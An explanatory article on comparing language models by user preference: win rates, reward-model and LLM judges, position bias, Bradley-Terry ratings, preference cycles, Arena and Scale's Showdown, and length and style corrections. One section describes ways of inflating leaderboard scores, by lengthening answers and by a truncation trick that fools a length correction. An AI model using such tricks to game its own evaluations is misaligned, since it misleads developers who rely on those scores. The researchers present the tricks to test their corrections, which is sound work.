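# Comparing how well two language models match user preferences on held-out prompts

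## The parts of a head-to-head test

A head-to-head test compares two language models, the programs that write the replies in assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Both models receive the same prompts, and for each prompt a judge decides which answer is better. The result is a win rate, the share of prompts on which the judge prefers one model's answer, with a tie counting as half. Developers run these tests to decide whether a new version should replace an old one, and public leaderboards combine many of them to rank models from different companies. The prompts have to be held out, meaning that neither model was trained on them, because a model trained on a prompt may do well on it without having improved on anything else.

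The best-known example is Chatbot Arena, a public website now called Arena. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. A visitor types any prompt, two anonymous models answer side by side, and the visitor votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site shows the models' names only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast with the names in view do not count towards the ranking.

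Arena asks voters to compare two models' answers rather than score each out of ten, and there is good evidence for that choice. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analyzed 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on pairs of models that did not change during that time. On the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. But in 2024, when visitors cast most of the votes, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. People had become harder to satisfy but still preferred the same model, so a score out of ten from 2023 would not have been comparable with one given a year later.

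### Prompts and answers

The evaluator starts by choosing prompts. One model can beat another on a sample of everyday requests and lose to it on a list of hard programming questions, so a win rate depends on the prompts used.

Each model then writes one answer to each prompt under fixed settings. Language models choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Near zero, the model nearly always picks the most likely next word, and at higher values its answers vary from run to run. The evaluator also fixes the maximum length, any standing instructions that come before the prompt, and access to tools such as web search. If only one model can search the web, a win may have little to do with the models themselves.

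### Judges and the preferences behind them

The judge can be a user, a hired rater or a program. A user's explicit vote is the most direct evidence of preference, because the user sees both answers and picks one. Most people who use a chat assistant never vote, but evaluators can infer preferences from other things they do. A follow-up message such as "that isn't what I asked" is evidence against the previous answer. An edit is more informative. If a user rewrites the second paragraph of an email the model drafted before sending it, the evaluator has two versions of the text and a fair idea of which one the user wanted. Some users also state their preferences in a profile, such as being a nurse who wants short answers with doses in metric units.

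Messages, edits and profiles do not concern the answers in the test. A complaint, for example, is about an earlier answer to a different prompt, perhaps from a third model. The evaluator can use this evidence to form an inferred preference, an estimate of what the user would choose, but then needs a way to apply that estimate to two new answers. Evaluators do this with learned judges, of which there are two main kinds.

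A reward model gives an answer a score. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, describe the usual construction: take a language model, remove the part that picks the next word, and put in its place a single layer that turns the model's internal representation of the prompt and answer into one number. In their example, which asks what mitochondria do, a short correct answer scores 1.23 and a wordy wrong one −0.92. The training data are pairs of answers with a record of which one people preferred, and training adjusts the scores until the differences between them fit those choices. The link between score and choice is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

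P(answer 1 beats answer 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂))

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two scores. Equal scores give a chance of 50%, and the gap of 2.15 between the two mitochondria answers gives about 90%.

An LLM judge is a general-purpose large language model (LLM) instructed to compare two answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang et al., 2023) describes the basic form, in which the judge receives the user's question and both answers, then outputs whether the first is better, the second is better, or they tie. The judge needs no further training. The evaluator can change the criteria by rewriting the instructions, or add a user's profile and past messages to them.

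The two kinds of judge have different weaknesses. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested both on the same pairs in *JEV-as-a-Judge*. On 1,500 ordinary preference pairs, a small reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, picked the better answer 94.0% of the time, compared with 92.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On 350 harder pairs, where the judge had to work out which answer was objectively correct, the reward model fell to 71.1%, while GPT-6 Astra scored 93.1%.

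Preferences also shape the models under test. In preference training, a developer makes a model more likely to produce the sort of answer that people chose. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, describe two routes, both of which start from a prompt with a chosen and a rejected answer. The older route has two stages. The developer first trains a reward model on the pairs and then applies reinforcement learning: the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The other route, direct preference optimization (DPO), does without a separate reward model and trains the language model on the pairs themselves. It works with the quantity

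margin = β × [log(π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − log(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected))]

where π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, π_ref is the probability from a frozen reference model, and β sets how strongly training holds the model to that reference. DPO puts this margin into the Bradley–Terry formula in place of s₁ − s₂ and adjusts the model so that the formula predicts the recorded choices. The margin grows when the model favours the chosen answer over the rejected one by more than the reference model does. Since preference data can feed both the model and its judge, the two may have learned from the same choices, which complicates any win that follows.

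### Both orders, and ties

The order in which an LLM judge reads two answers can change its verdict. Zheng and colleagues called this position bias and measured it in 2023 with a hard test. They had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, which gave pairs of very similar answers, and showed every pair to the judge in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts in 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in 24%. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favored whichever answer came first.

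An evaluator who shows a judge two answers in only one order cannot separate the judge's preference from the effect of position. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) prove this in *BayesJudge* for a simple model of a judge. The model uses log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of one verdict's probability to the other's. When A's answer comes first, the log-odds in its favour are the judge's preference plus a bonus for first place. When it comes second, they are the same preference minus the same bonus, so the average of the two is the preference alone. Suppose a judge picks A's answer 80% of the time when it comes first and 40% of the time when it comes second. An evaluator who used only one order would report either a large lead for A or a lead for B. Averaging the log-odds from both orders gives a 62% preference for A.

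Most evaluators use a blunter rule, which also goes back to Zheng and colleagues. The judge sees each pair twice, once in each order, and a model wins only if the judge prefers its answer both times. Otherwise the pair is a tie. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), a study of systems that look up documents before answering, applies this rule to every pair, with the judge's temperature at zero and its random seed fixed. The rule doubles the number of judge calls. Evaluators can avoid this by showing each pair once and assigning the sides at random, so that over many prompts the bias helps both models equally. Tests with human voters generally have to work this way, since few people would be willing to judge the same pair twice.

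Counting a verdict as a tie when it changes after the swap discards little information. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) compares four judges' verdicts with the known correct choices in JudgeBench, a set of response pairs. A judge's first verdict was right 60–69% of the time on pairs where it kept that verdict after the swap, and 47–51% of the time, about chance, on pairs where the verdict changed.

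Whether the second call is still worth paying for depends partly on the judge. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) measured how many more verdicts change when the answers swap places than when the judge receives the same request again. The excess was at most 6 in 100 for five LLM judges from 2026, compared with 37 and 21 for two from 2024. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) also found almost no position bias in five models, but tested it on pairs of identical answers, where a judge can declare a tie. Zheng and colleagues' 2023 judges passed the same check but failed on answers that differed slightly, so the result from Lukassen and colleagues, who used answers that really differed, is more persuasive.

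Other judges still show strong position bias. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, a new and much cheaper kind of judge that returns a probability for each option and writes no text. All eight had the bias, with an excess of up to 24 in 100. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), a panel of four judges with downloadable weights changed the winner on 55% of pairs when the answers were swapped, and the one built on Google's Gemma did so on 79%. With a judge like that, the tie rule prevents a false winner but leaves very little evidence of which model is better. A judge that always picked the first answer would turn every prompt into a tie and give any two models a win rate of 50%.

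When a reward model scores each answer separately, the order of the answers can't affect the scores. Ties are also rare, because two scores are seldom exactly equal.

Some verdicts change for no visible reason. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) had two LLM judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, evaluate the same pairs ten times in the same order, and about 3% to 8% of verdicts differed from the rest. Fixing and publishing the judge's version and settings reduces this noise but does not remove it.

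### From verdicts to rating points

Suppose an evaluator gives models A and B the same 400 held-out prompts, and a judge sees every pair of answers in both orders. Model A wins on 212 prompts, loses on 148 and ties on 40. Each tie counts as half a win, so A's win rate is (212 + 20) / 400, or 58%.

Leaderboards usually turn win rates into ratings, again with the Bradley–Terry formula. The competitors are now whole models, and s₁ and s₂ are their strengths. By a convention from chess, a gap of 400 points stands for odds of ten to one, which gives

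rating gap = 400 × log₁₀(win rate / (1 − win rate))

For A the odds are 0.58 / 0.42, or 1.38, and the gap is about 56 points.

With only two models, the rating adds nothing to the win rate. It becomes useful when there are many models and some pairs haven't been compared directly, because rating gaps add up. If A leads B by 56 points and B leads a third model, C, by 56, then A should lead C by 112, which corresponds to a win rate of 66%. In the same way, an evaluator can compare A and B by testing each against a baseline, a fixed third model. All this assumes that one number per model is enough. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, no set of ratings can reproduce the results.

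The Bradley–Terry formula has no place for ties. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) works around this by recording half a win for each side, which treats a tie as a sign of equal strength. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) questions whether it is. In three sets of Arena votes, 30–40% were draws. In the largest set, draws were 37% more likely on very easy prompts, while the gap between the two models' ratings made hardly any difference. If an evaluator adds 100 prompts to the 400 above, all so easy that both models answer them equally well, A still wins 212 and loses 148, but its win rate drops to 56.4% and its lead to about 45 points, even though neither model has changed. If the evaluator leaves out ties altogether, A's win rate is 58.9% and its lead is 62 points.

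Zhang, Meng and colleagues show that when a judge must always pick a winner, readers cannot tell a real preference from a guess between equally good responses. It is better to let the judge declare a tie and to publish the number of wins, losses and ties, so that readers can redo the calculation.

Even with the counts, a 58% win rate for A doesn't show whose preferences A satisfied. Every user might have liked A's answers a little more often than B's, or 58% of users might have always preferred A and the other 42% always preferred B. In the second case, switching everyone to A would be a poor decision for a large minority. The verdicts also don't reliably show why A won. Its answers may have been right more often, or they may have been longer and had more headings. A different set of 400 prompts would also have produced a somewhat different figure.

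Evaluators disagree about how much of this matters. Some take the users' choice as the standard and see no need to ask for reasons. Others want to remove the effect of length and formatting before they count a win. A third group wants to judge each answer by the wishes of the person who asked, and a fourth doubts that people reliably prefer the answer that is better for them.

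## The view that users' choices are the standard

On the simplest view, the better model is the one whose answers users choose more often, and the evaluator should report the win rate without adjustment. Much of what people ask a chat assistant for has no correct answer. Someone who wants a wedding toast knows the couple, the guests and roughly how long the guests will listen. An evaluator who overrules that person's choice because the winning toast was too flowery is only substituting their own taste for the user's. Users do make mistakes, but an evaluator who wants to correct their choices needs a standard that comes from outside the votes.

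Zhang and Ranganath (2025) prove in *Preference learning made easy* that if a model's score is based only on preference data and meets two conditions, the score is a form of win rate.

### The theorem

Zhang and Ranganath start with how preference data are collected. Someone draws a prompt, gets an answer to it from each of two sources, and asks a person to pick one. The data therefore depend on a distribution of prompts, two distributions of answers, and the probability that a person prefers one given answer to another. The evaluator chooses the prompts and the two sources, here the model under test and its opponent, while the voters supply the preferences.

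Preference-consistency is a condition on the smallest possible test, which has one prompt, one fixed answer from the model and one fixed answer from the opponent. It requires the model's score to rise whenever the chance that people prefer its answer rises. Without this condition, a model could score well while writing only answers that people reject.

Prevalence-consistency means that every case counts in proportion to how often it occurs. If 70% of the prompts are everyday requests and 30% are programming questions, the overall score must be 0.7 times the score on everyday requests plus 0.3 times the score on programming questions. Likewise, if the model or its opponent answers a prompt in several ways, each answer must count in proportion to how often it is given.

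Only one family of scores meets both conditions:

score = average of h(P(people prefer the model's answer to the opponent's))

The average runs over prompts, the model's answers and the opponent's answers, each weighted by how often it occurs. The function h can be any strictly increasing function. If h leaves the probability unchanged, the score is the ordinary win rate.

The proof uses the fact that any test is a mixture of the smallest possible tests. Prevalence-consistency makes the overall score a weighted average of the scores on those small tests, and preference-consistency makes each of those scores equal to h applied to a preference probability. Suppose a model answers a prompt briefly 70% of the time and at length 30% of the time, while its opponent always gives the same reply. People prefer the brief answer to that reply 60% of the time and the long answer 40% of the time. If h(p)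 = p, the score must be 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54, or 54%.

The choice of h can change which model ranks higher. Say model A wins 60% of the votes against some opponent on every prompt, while model B wins 95% on half the prompts and 20% on the other half. A is ahead on plain win rate, 60% to 57.5%. If h converts each probability to log-odds before averaging, B is ahead, 0.78 to 0.41. Both scores satisfy the theorem. The plain win rate has the practical advantage that one vote per prompt is enough to estimate it. Averaging log-odds requires the underlying probability on each prompt, which can't be determined from a single vote.

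When a reward model follows the Bradley–Terry formula, the log-odds that a person prefers one answer to another equal the difference between the answers' reward scores. A language model's average reward on its own fresh answers is then its win rate expressed in log-odds, apart from a constant that depends on the opponent. If the formula doesn't describe people's preferences correctly, this equivalence fails.

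Accuracy on stored pairs is not prevalence-consistent, because it doesn't weight answers by how often the model writes them. Developers often keep a file of old answer pairs, with people's choices, and check how often the model in training favors the chosen answer. In DPO, which trains directly on such pairs, a pair counts as correct when the margin is positive. For example, a model might originally write the chosen answer to a prompt 1% of the time, the rejected answer 2% of the time, and another good answer 97% of the time. If training swaps the first two percentages, the pair now counts as correct. If training also replaces the other good answer with something worse, users will like the model less, but the accuracy will not reflect that. Zhang and Ranganath cite earlier experiments in which this kind of accuracy had little correlation with win rate, and they recommend using win rate to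 choose between saved versions of a model.

### What the evaluator still has to choose

The theorem does not help choose the prompts, the opponent or the people whose preferences count. Suppose A beats B on 70% of everyday requests and 40% of programming questions. A's win rate is then 55% on an even mix and 46% when 80% of the prompts are about programming, and both figures are correct.

Which people vote can matter as much. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) fitted separate rankings to Arena votes in different language families. Grok-4 ranked in the top five of the 52 models overall but last on votes in Afro-Asiatic languages, the family that includes Arabic and Hebrew. Rankings based on fewer votes are noisier, so part of that drop may be due to chance. Still, an overall win rate mostly reflects the preferences of the groups that cast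 the most votes.

The preferences can also come from a model instead of people. In their experiments, Zhang and Ranganath trained a judge model and used it both to supply the preference labels and to measure the win rates. The theorem holds for the judge's preferences exactly as it would for users', but it doesn't establish whether the two agree.

Prevalence-consistency is also open to dispute. An evaluator might want to rate a model by its worst category of prompts, so that good recipe answers can't make up for bad medical ones. That rule isn't irrational, but the condition excludes it from the start because it isn't a weighted average.

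### Direct matches and baselines

An evaluator can compare two models directly or compare each with a baseline. With 400 prompts, the direct comparison takes 400 verdicts and the baseline method takes 800. The baseline method needs fewer verdicts when there are many models. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, compared 22 models on 750 prompts. Comparing every pair took 173,250 verdicts per judge, and using one baseline took 16,500.

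The baseline route derives a third result from two known ones using the Bradley–Terry rule that rating gaps add up, which means that odds multiply. In Zhang and Ranganath's example, A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time. The odds are 1.5 times 2.33, or 3.5 to 1, so A must beat C about 77.8% of the time.

Real preferences need not obey this. Suppose the users of three models fall into three groups:

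| Share of users | Favorite | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | A | B | C |
| 40% | B | C | A |
| 30% | C | A | B |

As before, A beats B with 60% of the votes and B beats C with 70%. But A gets only 30% against C, although the formula gives it 77.8%. The majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, which is a preference cycle.

Now let C be the baseline. B scores 70% against it and A scores 30%, so the evaluator picks B. But when users see A and B side by side, 60% choose A. A leaderboard that includes this direct match can still rank B above A. With equal numbers of votes on all three pairs, B's average win rate is 55%, C's is 50% and A's is 45%, and the Bradley–Terry ratings follow the same order. No model is the best of the three, since each loses to one of the others. But an evaluator who only has to choose between A and B can rely on the direct match, which favors A.

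Each user's ranking is consistent, and the cycle comes from adding the rankings up. If the rows were three kinds of prompt instead, even one consistent judge would produce the cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that if people rank answers at random, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows. With three people and three answers, the chance is 1 in 18. People don't rank answers at random, so these results don't predict how often real votes produce cycles.

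A standard reward model can't represent cyclic preferences, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A, because it gives each answer a single score. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) presents a model that represents each answer with several numbers. This model predicted deliberately cyclic preferences almost perfectly, far better than ordinary reward models did.

### How often the baseline route goes wrong

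Cycles occur in real votes. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) identifies one in an Arena data set, among three early models, RWKV-4-Raven-14B, ChatGLM-6B and GPT4All-13B-Snoozy. Another model in the set beat all the others, so the cycle did not affect which model ranked first.

Cycles seem to be rare, though. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 language models. Statistical models that allow cycles predicted unseen votes hardly any better than those that rule them out. Bakshi and colleagues also compared the direct results for pairs of language models that shared at least three opponents with the results implied by those opponents. For unrelated language models, the direct and implied results agreed almost exactly on average. This is reassuring for leaderboards, but less so for a test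 with a single baseline, which can't average out the oddities of one opponent.

Indirect comparison was less accurate for closely related models. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of the 7,797 direct votes that picked a winner, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. Between two versions of the same model, the log-odds of a win were 1.37 times what Bradley–Terry ratings predicted, enough to turn a predicted 70% into 76%. Bakshi and colleagues' explanation is that near-copies behave alike in most ways, so a vote between them depends on the few details where they differ. Between unrelated models, many other differences also affect votes, some favoring one model and some the other.

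A developer deciding whether to replace an old version of a model with a new one is comparing this kind of pair. The better version will usually still get the higher rating, since correcting for the effect barely changed the leaderboard's order, but the gap between the two ratings will tend to be too small.

With LLM judges, the choice of baseline has a clearer effect on rankings. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4-Turbo to compare 20 models on AlpacaEval, which normally has one fixed baseline, and made each model the baseline in turn. Only 20% of the models kept the same rank with every baseline. When each pair of answers was judged in both orders, there were no cycles in the models' overall results, but the sizes of the wins were inconsistent. GPT-4-Turbo, which was also one of the models compared, tied with GPT-4o at 50%, and GPT-4o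 scored 68% against Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4-Turbo should then also have scored 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it scored 72%.

On individual prompts, the judge's preferences among three models broke transitivity, the rule that a judge who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C, in 4% to 8% of cases. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge, this rose to 21% to 23%. Position bias accounted for some of these violations. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that others may arise because a language model follows one consistent ordering on some occasions and a different one on others, which makes its combined choices look incoherent. Xu and colleagues found that comparing every model with every other raised the rank correlation with Arena's human votes from 0.81 to 0.85.

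A baseline that is too strong or too weak can also make comparisons less informative. If A and B both lose to the baseline on a prompt, the evaluator learns little about which of them wrote the better answer. In the study by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, the strongest model, o3, beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts. A very weak baseline causes the same problem because both models usually beat it, and the best baselines in the study were mid-ranked models. Don-Yehiya and colleagues advise comparing all pairs directly when there are three models or fewer. With three models, this takes no more comparisons than using an outside baseline, and with two it takes half as many.

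### Live votes on Arena

Live voting applies this view most fully, because the person who judges the answers also wrote the prompt and wanted a reply. The evaluator chooses neither the questions nor the criteria. Arena, also known for a time as LMArena, is by far the largest example. Its visitors had submitted more than 10 million comparisons by June 2026, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* (Constantin, 2026).

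Arena keeps the models anonymous so that visitors don't vote on a company's reputation. After each vote it draws two new models, even if the visitor stays in the same chat. The site's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), requires at least one of the two to be publicly available. Public models usually have equal chances of appearing, but Arena can show new and leading ones more often. A model needs at least 1,000 votes, and typically more, before it joins the leaderboard. Developers can test unreleased models under code names and see the results privately.

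Arena computes the scores by fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to all the votes together to find the model strengths that make the recorded votes most likely. It also reweights the votes, because some pairs of models are compared more often than others. Moondra and colleagues describe the method Arena's founders prescribed, which weights each vote in inverse proportion to how common its pair is. If 5% of all votes are between A and B and 1% are between A and C, each vote between A and C counts five times as much as each vote between A and B.

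The three-model cycle shows why reweighting is necessary. A beats B and loses to C, so A's score would go up if Arena showed A and B together more often. Arena states that reweighting keeps its scores unbiased whatever the sampling probabilities. Reweighting does correct for some pairs being shown more often than others, but one score per model still can't fit a cycle or the lopsided votes between near-copies.

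Most of the evidence behind any two models' ratings comes from votes comparing them with other models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) points out that the two may never have been compared directly, because the score relies on transitivity. To find out whether users prefer A to B, it is therefore better to look for direct votes first and use the ratings if there are too few. Outsiders can sometimes do this, because Arena releases part of its data and LMArena's *Arena-Rank* provides the code for the ratings.

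Arena defends its method by arguing that good evaluation should reflect "real-world diversity and lived experience, not just expert opinion". It contrasts its users' judgment with static benchmarks, which use the same questions for every model. Arena has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells evaluations to AI developers and other companies. That business had reached $100 million in annualized revenue by June 2026. Arena also doesn't rely entirely on the plain win rate, since it corrects for style.

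### Votes inside ordinary conversations

People go to Arena to compare models, so some of their prompts are presumably tests rather than real requests for help. Scale AI, a data-labeling company, tries to avoid this by placing comparisons inside ordinary chats. In the procedure described in its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), registered users of Scale's chat application talk to whichever model they like. From time to time the application offers a comparison, which they can decline before they see any answer. If they accept, their current model and another model both reply to the message they just sent, with the models' names hidden.

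The user can choose the left answer, the right answer, "both good" or "both bad". The application then reveals the models' names and continues the conversation from the winning answer, or from the current model's answer after a tie. It also encourages the user to switch to the winner. Voting therefore has a small consequence for the user, which isn't true of most tests.

One of the two models is always the one the user was already talking to, so popular models would otherwise dominate the results. To prevent this, Scale first draws up a pool of pairs, giving priority to those with few votes or uncertain results, and then waits for a user who is already talking to one of the models in a pair. It computes the scores with the Bradley–Terry formula, counting a tie as half a win and adding a term for any advantage the current model may have.

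An advantage for the user's current model would be a serious flaw, since users chose that model and may like its manner. In *Voice Showdown*, Gosai, Gu and colleagues (2026) estimated this advantage at close to zero for the voice version of the test. They gave the current model a new voice for each comparison, so that users couldn't recognize it, and matched the two voices by gender. Comparisons appeared on fewer than 5% of voice prompts, and more than half came after the first exchange, which single-prompt tests don't cover.

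Scale AI argues that because voting is optional, each vote is a genuine choice made in real use. A product manager told Bloomberg for *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) that the voters are unpaid and live in more than 100 countries, but get free access to models that would otherwise cost hundreds of dollars a month. About 60% had taken part in three or fewer comparisons when Scale published its report, so a few enthusiasts were not deciding the results. But the voters weren't a cross-section of the public, since their median age was 31 and 89% had a college education.

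Scale AI also argues that standard benchmarks fail to predict these votes. It was surprised by how far apart two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 ranked. On a later version of the leaderboard, the chat version ranked 8th and the main version, at medium reasoning effort, ranked 24th. Scale AI concluded that high scores on capability tests don't carry over directly to everyday chat, though it acknowledged that OpenAI had optimized the main version for programming and agent work.

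The mix of prompts explains some results of this kind. Scale AI compared Claude models with and without extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before it replies. The thinking versions did better on difficult prompts. But most prompts were easy, and only 12.4% involved coding, so extended thinking brought no consistent advantage overall. That result holds for the average Showdown user, though a programmer who asks mostly hard questions would do better with the thinking version.

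## The view that style must be taken out of the verdict

Longer answers also tended to win in Showdown. Scale AI found that a model won only 20% of comparisons when its answer was 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) shorter than its opponent's, and 67% when it was 2,000 tokens longer. Many voters may have had good reason to prefer the longer answer, since it can contain more information. But a developer can also make a model write more without improving it in any other way, and a plain win rate counts wins from added length the same as wins from better content. On the second view, the evaluator should estimate how much of a lead comes from length and formatting, and subtract that before naming a winner.

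### Buying a win rate

The clearest evidence comes from AlpacaEval, an automatic test with 805 fixed prompts. On each prompt, an LLM judge compares a model's answer with a baseline's and outputs the probability that the model's answer is better. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) tested six models three times each, changing only the instructions. One run had no extra instruction, one asked for as much detail as possible, and one asked the model to be as concise as possible while still giving all the necessary information. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo was both the judge and the baseline. When it was also the model being tested, its detailed answers won against its ordinary answers 64.3% of the time, and its concise answers won 22.9% of the time.

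The same trick could change which of two models scored higher. Without extra instructions, Claude 2.1 scored 15.7% and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 15.8%. Asking Claude 2.1 for detail raised its score to 24.4%. A developer who compared that with GPT-4's ordinary score would have seen a lead of almost nine points and might have switched models. Adding the same sentence to GPT-4's instructions would have raised its score to 23.2%.

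If model A beats model B only because it writes more, asking B to write more is easier than replacing it. An evaluator usually wants to know about differences that a one-sentence instruction can't remove, such as whether the code runs or the diagnosis is right.

Incentives make the problem worse. AlpacaEval's creators did not correct for length at first, because human raters showed a similar preference for longer answers. Once the test became a public leaderboard, developers had a reason to lengthen answers far beyond what people would reward. Dubois and colleagues argue that a feature like length can predict preferences well until developers optimize for it. When they corrected the leaderboard for length, open models that had gone through preference training lost the most places. That fits the idea that these models had benefited from the judge's preference for length. This can happen without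 developers intending it, because a model trained on preferences that favor long answers will learn to write them.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

The correction estimates what the win rate would have been if both models' answers had been equally long. It has two steps, and the first is to fit a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. For a model m, a baseline b and a prompt x, the regression predicts the log-odds that the judge prefers the model's answer:

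log-odds = (θ_m − θ_b) + φ × tanh(d / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x

The first term is the model term. It is the difference between two general strengths, as in the Bradley–Terry formula.

The second is the length term, in which d is how much longer the model's answer is than the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of that difference across prompts, and φ is the effect of length on the judge's verdict for this pair of models. Tanh levels off as its input grows. A difference of one standard deviation gives 0.76, two give 0.96 and three give 0.995, so a model that already writes far more than the baseline gains almost nothing by writing even more.

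In the third term, γ_x measures how difficult prompt x is for the baseline, and the two ψ values set how strongly each model's result depends on that difficulty. For example, a baseline might be much better at programming than at anything else. Accounting for prompt difficulty makes the estimates of the other two terms more precise.

In the second step, the evaluator sets the length term to zero on every prompt, turns the remaining log-odds back into probabilities and averages them:

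length-controlled win rate = average over x of 1 / (1 + e^−[(θ_m − θ_b) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x])

The result still behaves like a win rate. A model scores 50% against itself, and if A scores 60% against B, then B scores 40% against A. Most simpler corrections, such as dividing the score by the length of the answers, lose these properties.

The regression can separate length from strength because the difference in length between a model's answers and the baseline's varies from prompt to prompt. It compares prompts on which the model wrote much more than the baseline with prompts on which the two wrote about the same amount. Dubois and colleagues estimate the prompt difficulties once, from all the models together, and then fit the other parameters for each model separately. Adding a new model to the leaderboard therefore leaves the old scores unchanged.

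### How well the correction worked

The table shows five of the six models before and after the correction, with all figures in percent.

| Model | Concise, plain | Concise, corrected | Standard, plain | Standard, corrected | Detailed, plain | Detailed, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
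| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 | 15.8 | 9.2 | 19.3 | 12.8 | 22.0 |

The gap between concise and detailed answers shrank from 41 points to 10 for GPT-4 Turbo and nearly disappeared for Mixtral. Dubois and colleagues report that the normalized standard deviation across the three runs fell from 25% to 10%. But in percentage points, Claude 2.1's gap fell only from 15.2 to 12.1, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's rose from 5.4 to 6.2. In log-odds, the scale the regression uses, both gaps shrank, Claude 2.1's by about 40% and GPT-3.5 Turbo's by about a third.

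Even after the correction, the extra sentence moves Claude 2.1 from five points behind GPT-4's ordinary answers to level with them. The correction may be flawed, or the detailed answers may really have been better. The test can't distinguish between these explanations, because the instruction changed the content of the models' answers as well as their length.

The other check was agreement with human votes on Arena. Removing the effect of length raised the judge's rank correlation with those votes from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. The votes, from 2024, were not corrected for style, so they reflected any preference the voters had for longer answers. The judge had therefore probably been giving length more weight than the voters did, but the check doesn't show that length should have no weight. The correlation also depends on which models are compared. LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality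 Benchmarks*, published in April 2024 by the research group that then ran Arena, put it at 0.91 for 20 top Arena models.

The correction changed the leaderboard considerably. GPT-4's June 2023 version rose 20 places. Before the correction, a Mistral model from the company Snorkel, trained with DPO, scored 34.9% and Claude 3 Opus scored 29.0%. The Mistral model's answers were nearly twice as long. After the correction, the Mistral model scored 30.0% and Claude 3 Opus scored 40.4%.

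A correction can also create a new way to cheat. Suppose a developer cuts a model's answers to a few characters, except those that are much better than the baseline's and about as long. The model then loses with its short answers and wins with the rest, so a simple regression attributes the losses to length and predicts a high win rate at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues tried this on GPT-4's answers, the plain win rate was 3.7%, and the simple regression raised it to 25.9%. They therefore added a penalty on large values of φ, so that the regression attributes poor results first to the model's weakness and only then to length. This cut the score to 12.2%, still more than three times the plain rate.

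They also tried averaging two win rates, one on prompts where the model's answer was longer and one on prompts where it was shorter. This method needs no regression, but the truncation trick added 40.8 points to its result.

### Arena's style control

Arena had a similar problem with human voters. In 2024 the small model GPT-4o mini ranked surprisingly high there, and Claude models ranked lower than many people's experience of them suggested. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) traces part of this to style and introduces a correction, which adds four terms to the Bradley–Terry regression:

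log-odds(A beats B) = (β_A − β_B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

The β values are the models' strengths. The z values are the differences between the two answers in length and in the number of Markdown headers, lists and pieces of bold text. Each γ is the effect of one of these differences on the vote. The regression estimates the β and γ values together from the votes, and the leaderboard then ranks the models by β alone.

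The difference in each feature is relative to the total, (a − b) / (a + b). Answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 0.02 on this measure, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens both times. LMSYS then put the four features on a common scale, so that readers could compare their coefficients:

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
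| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

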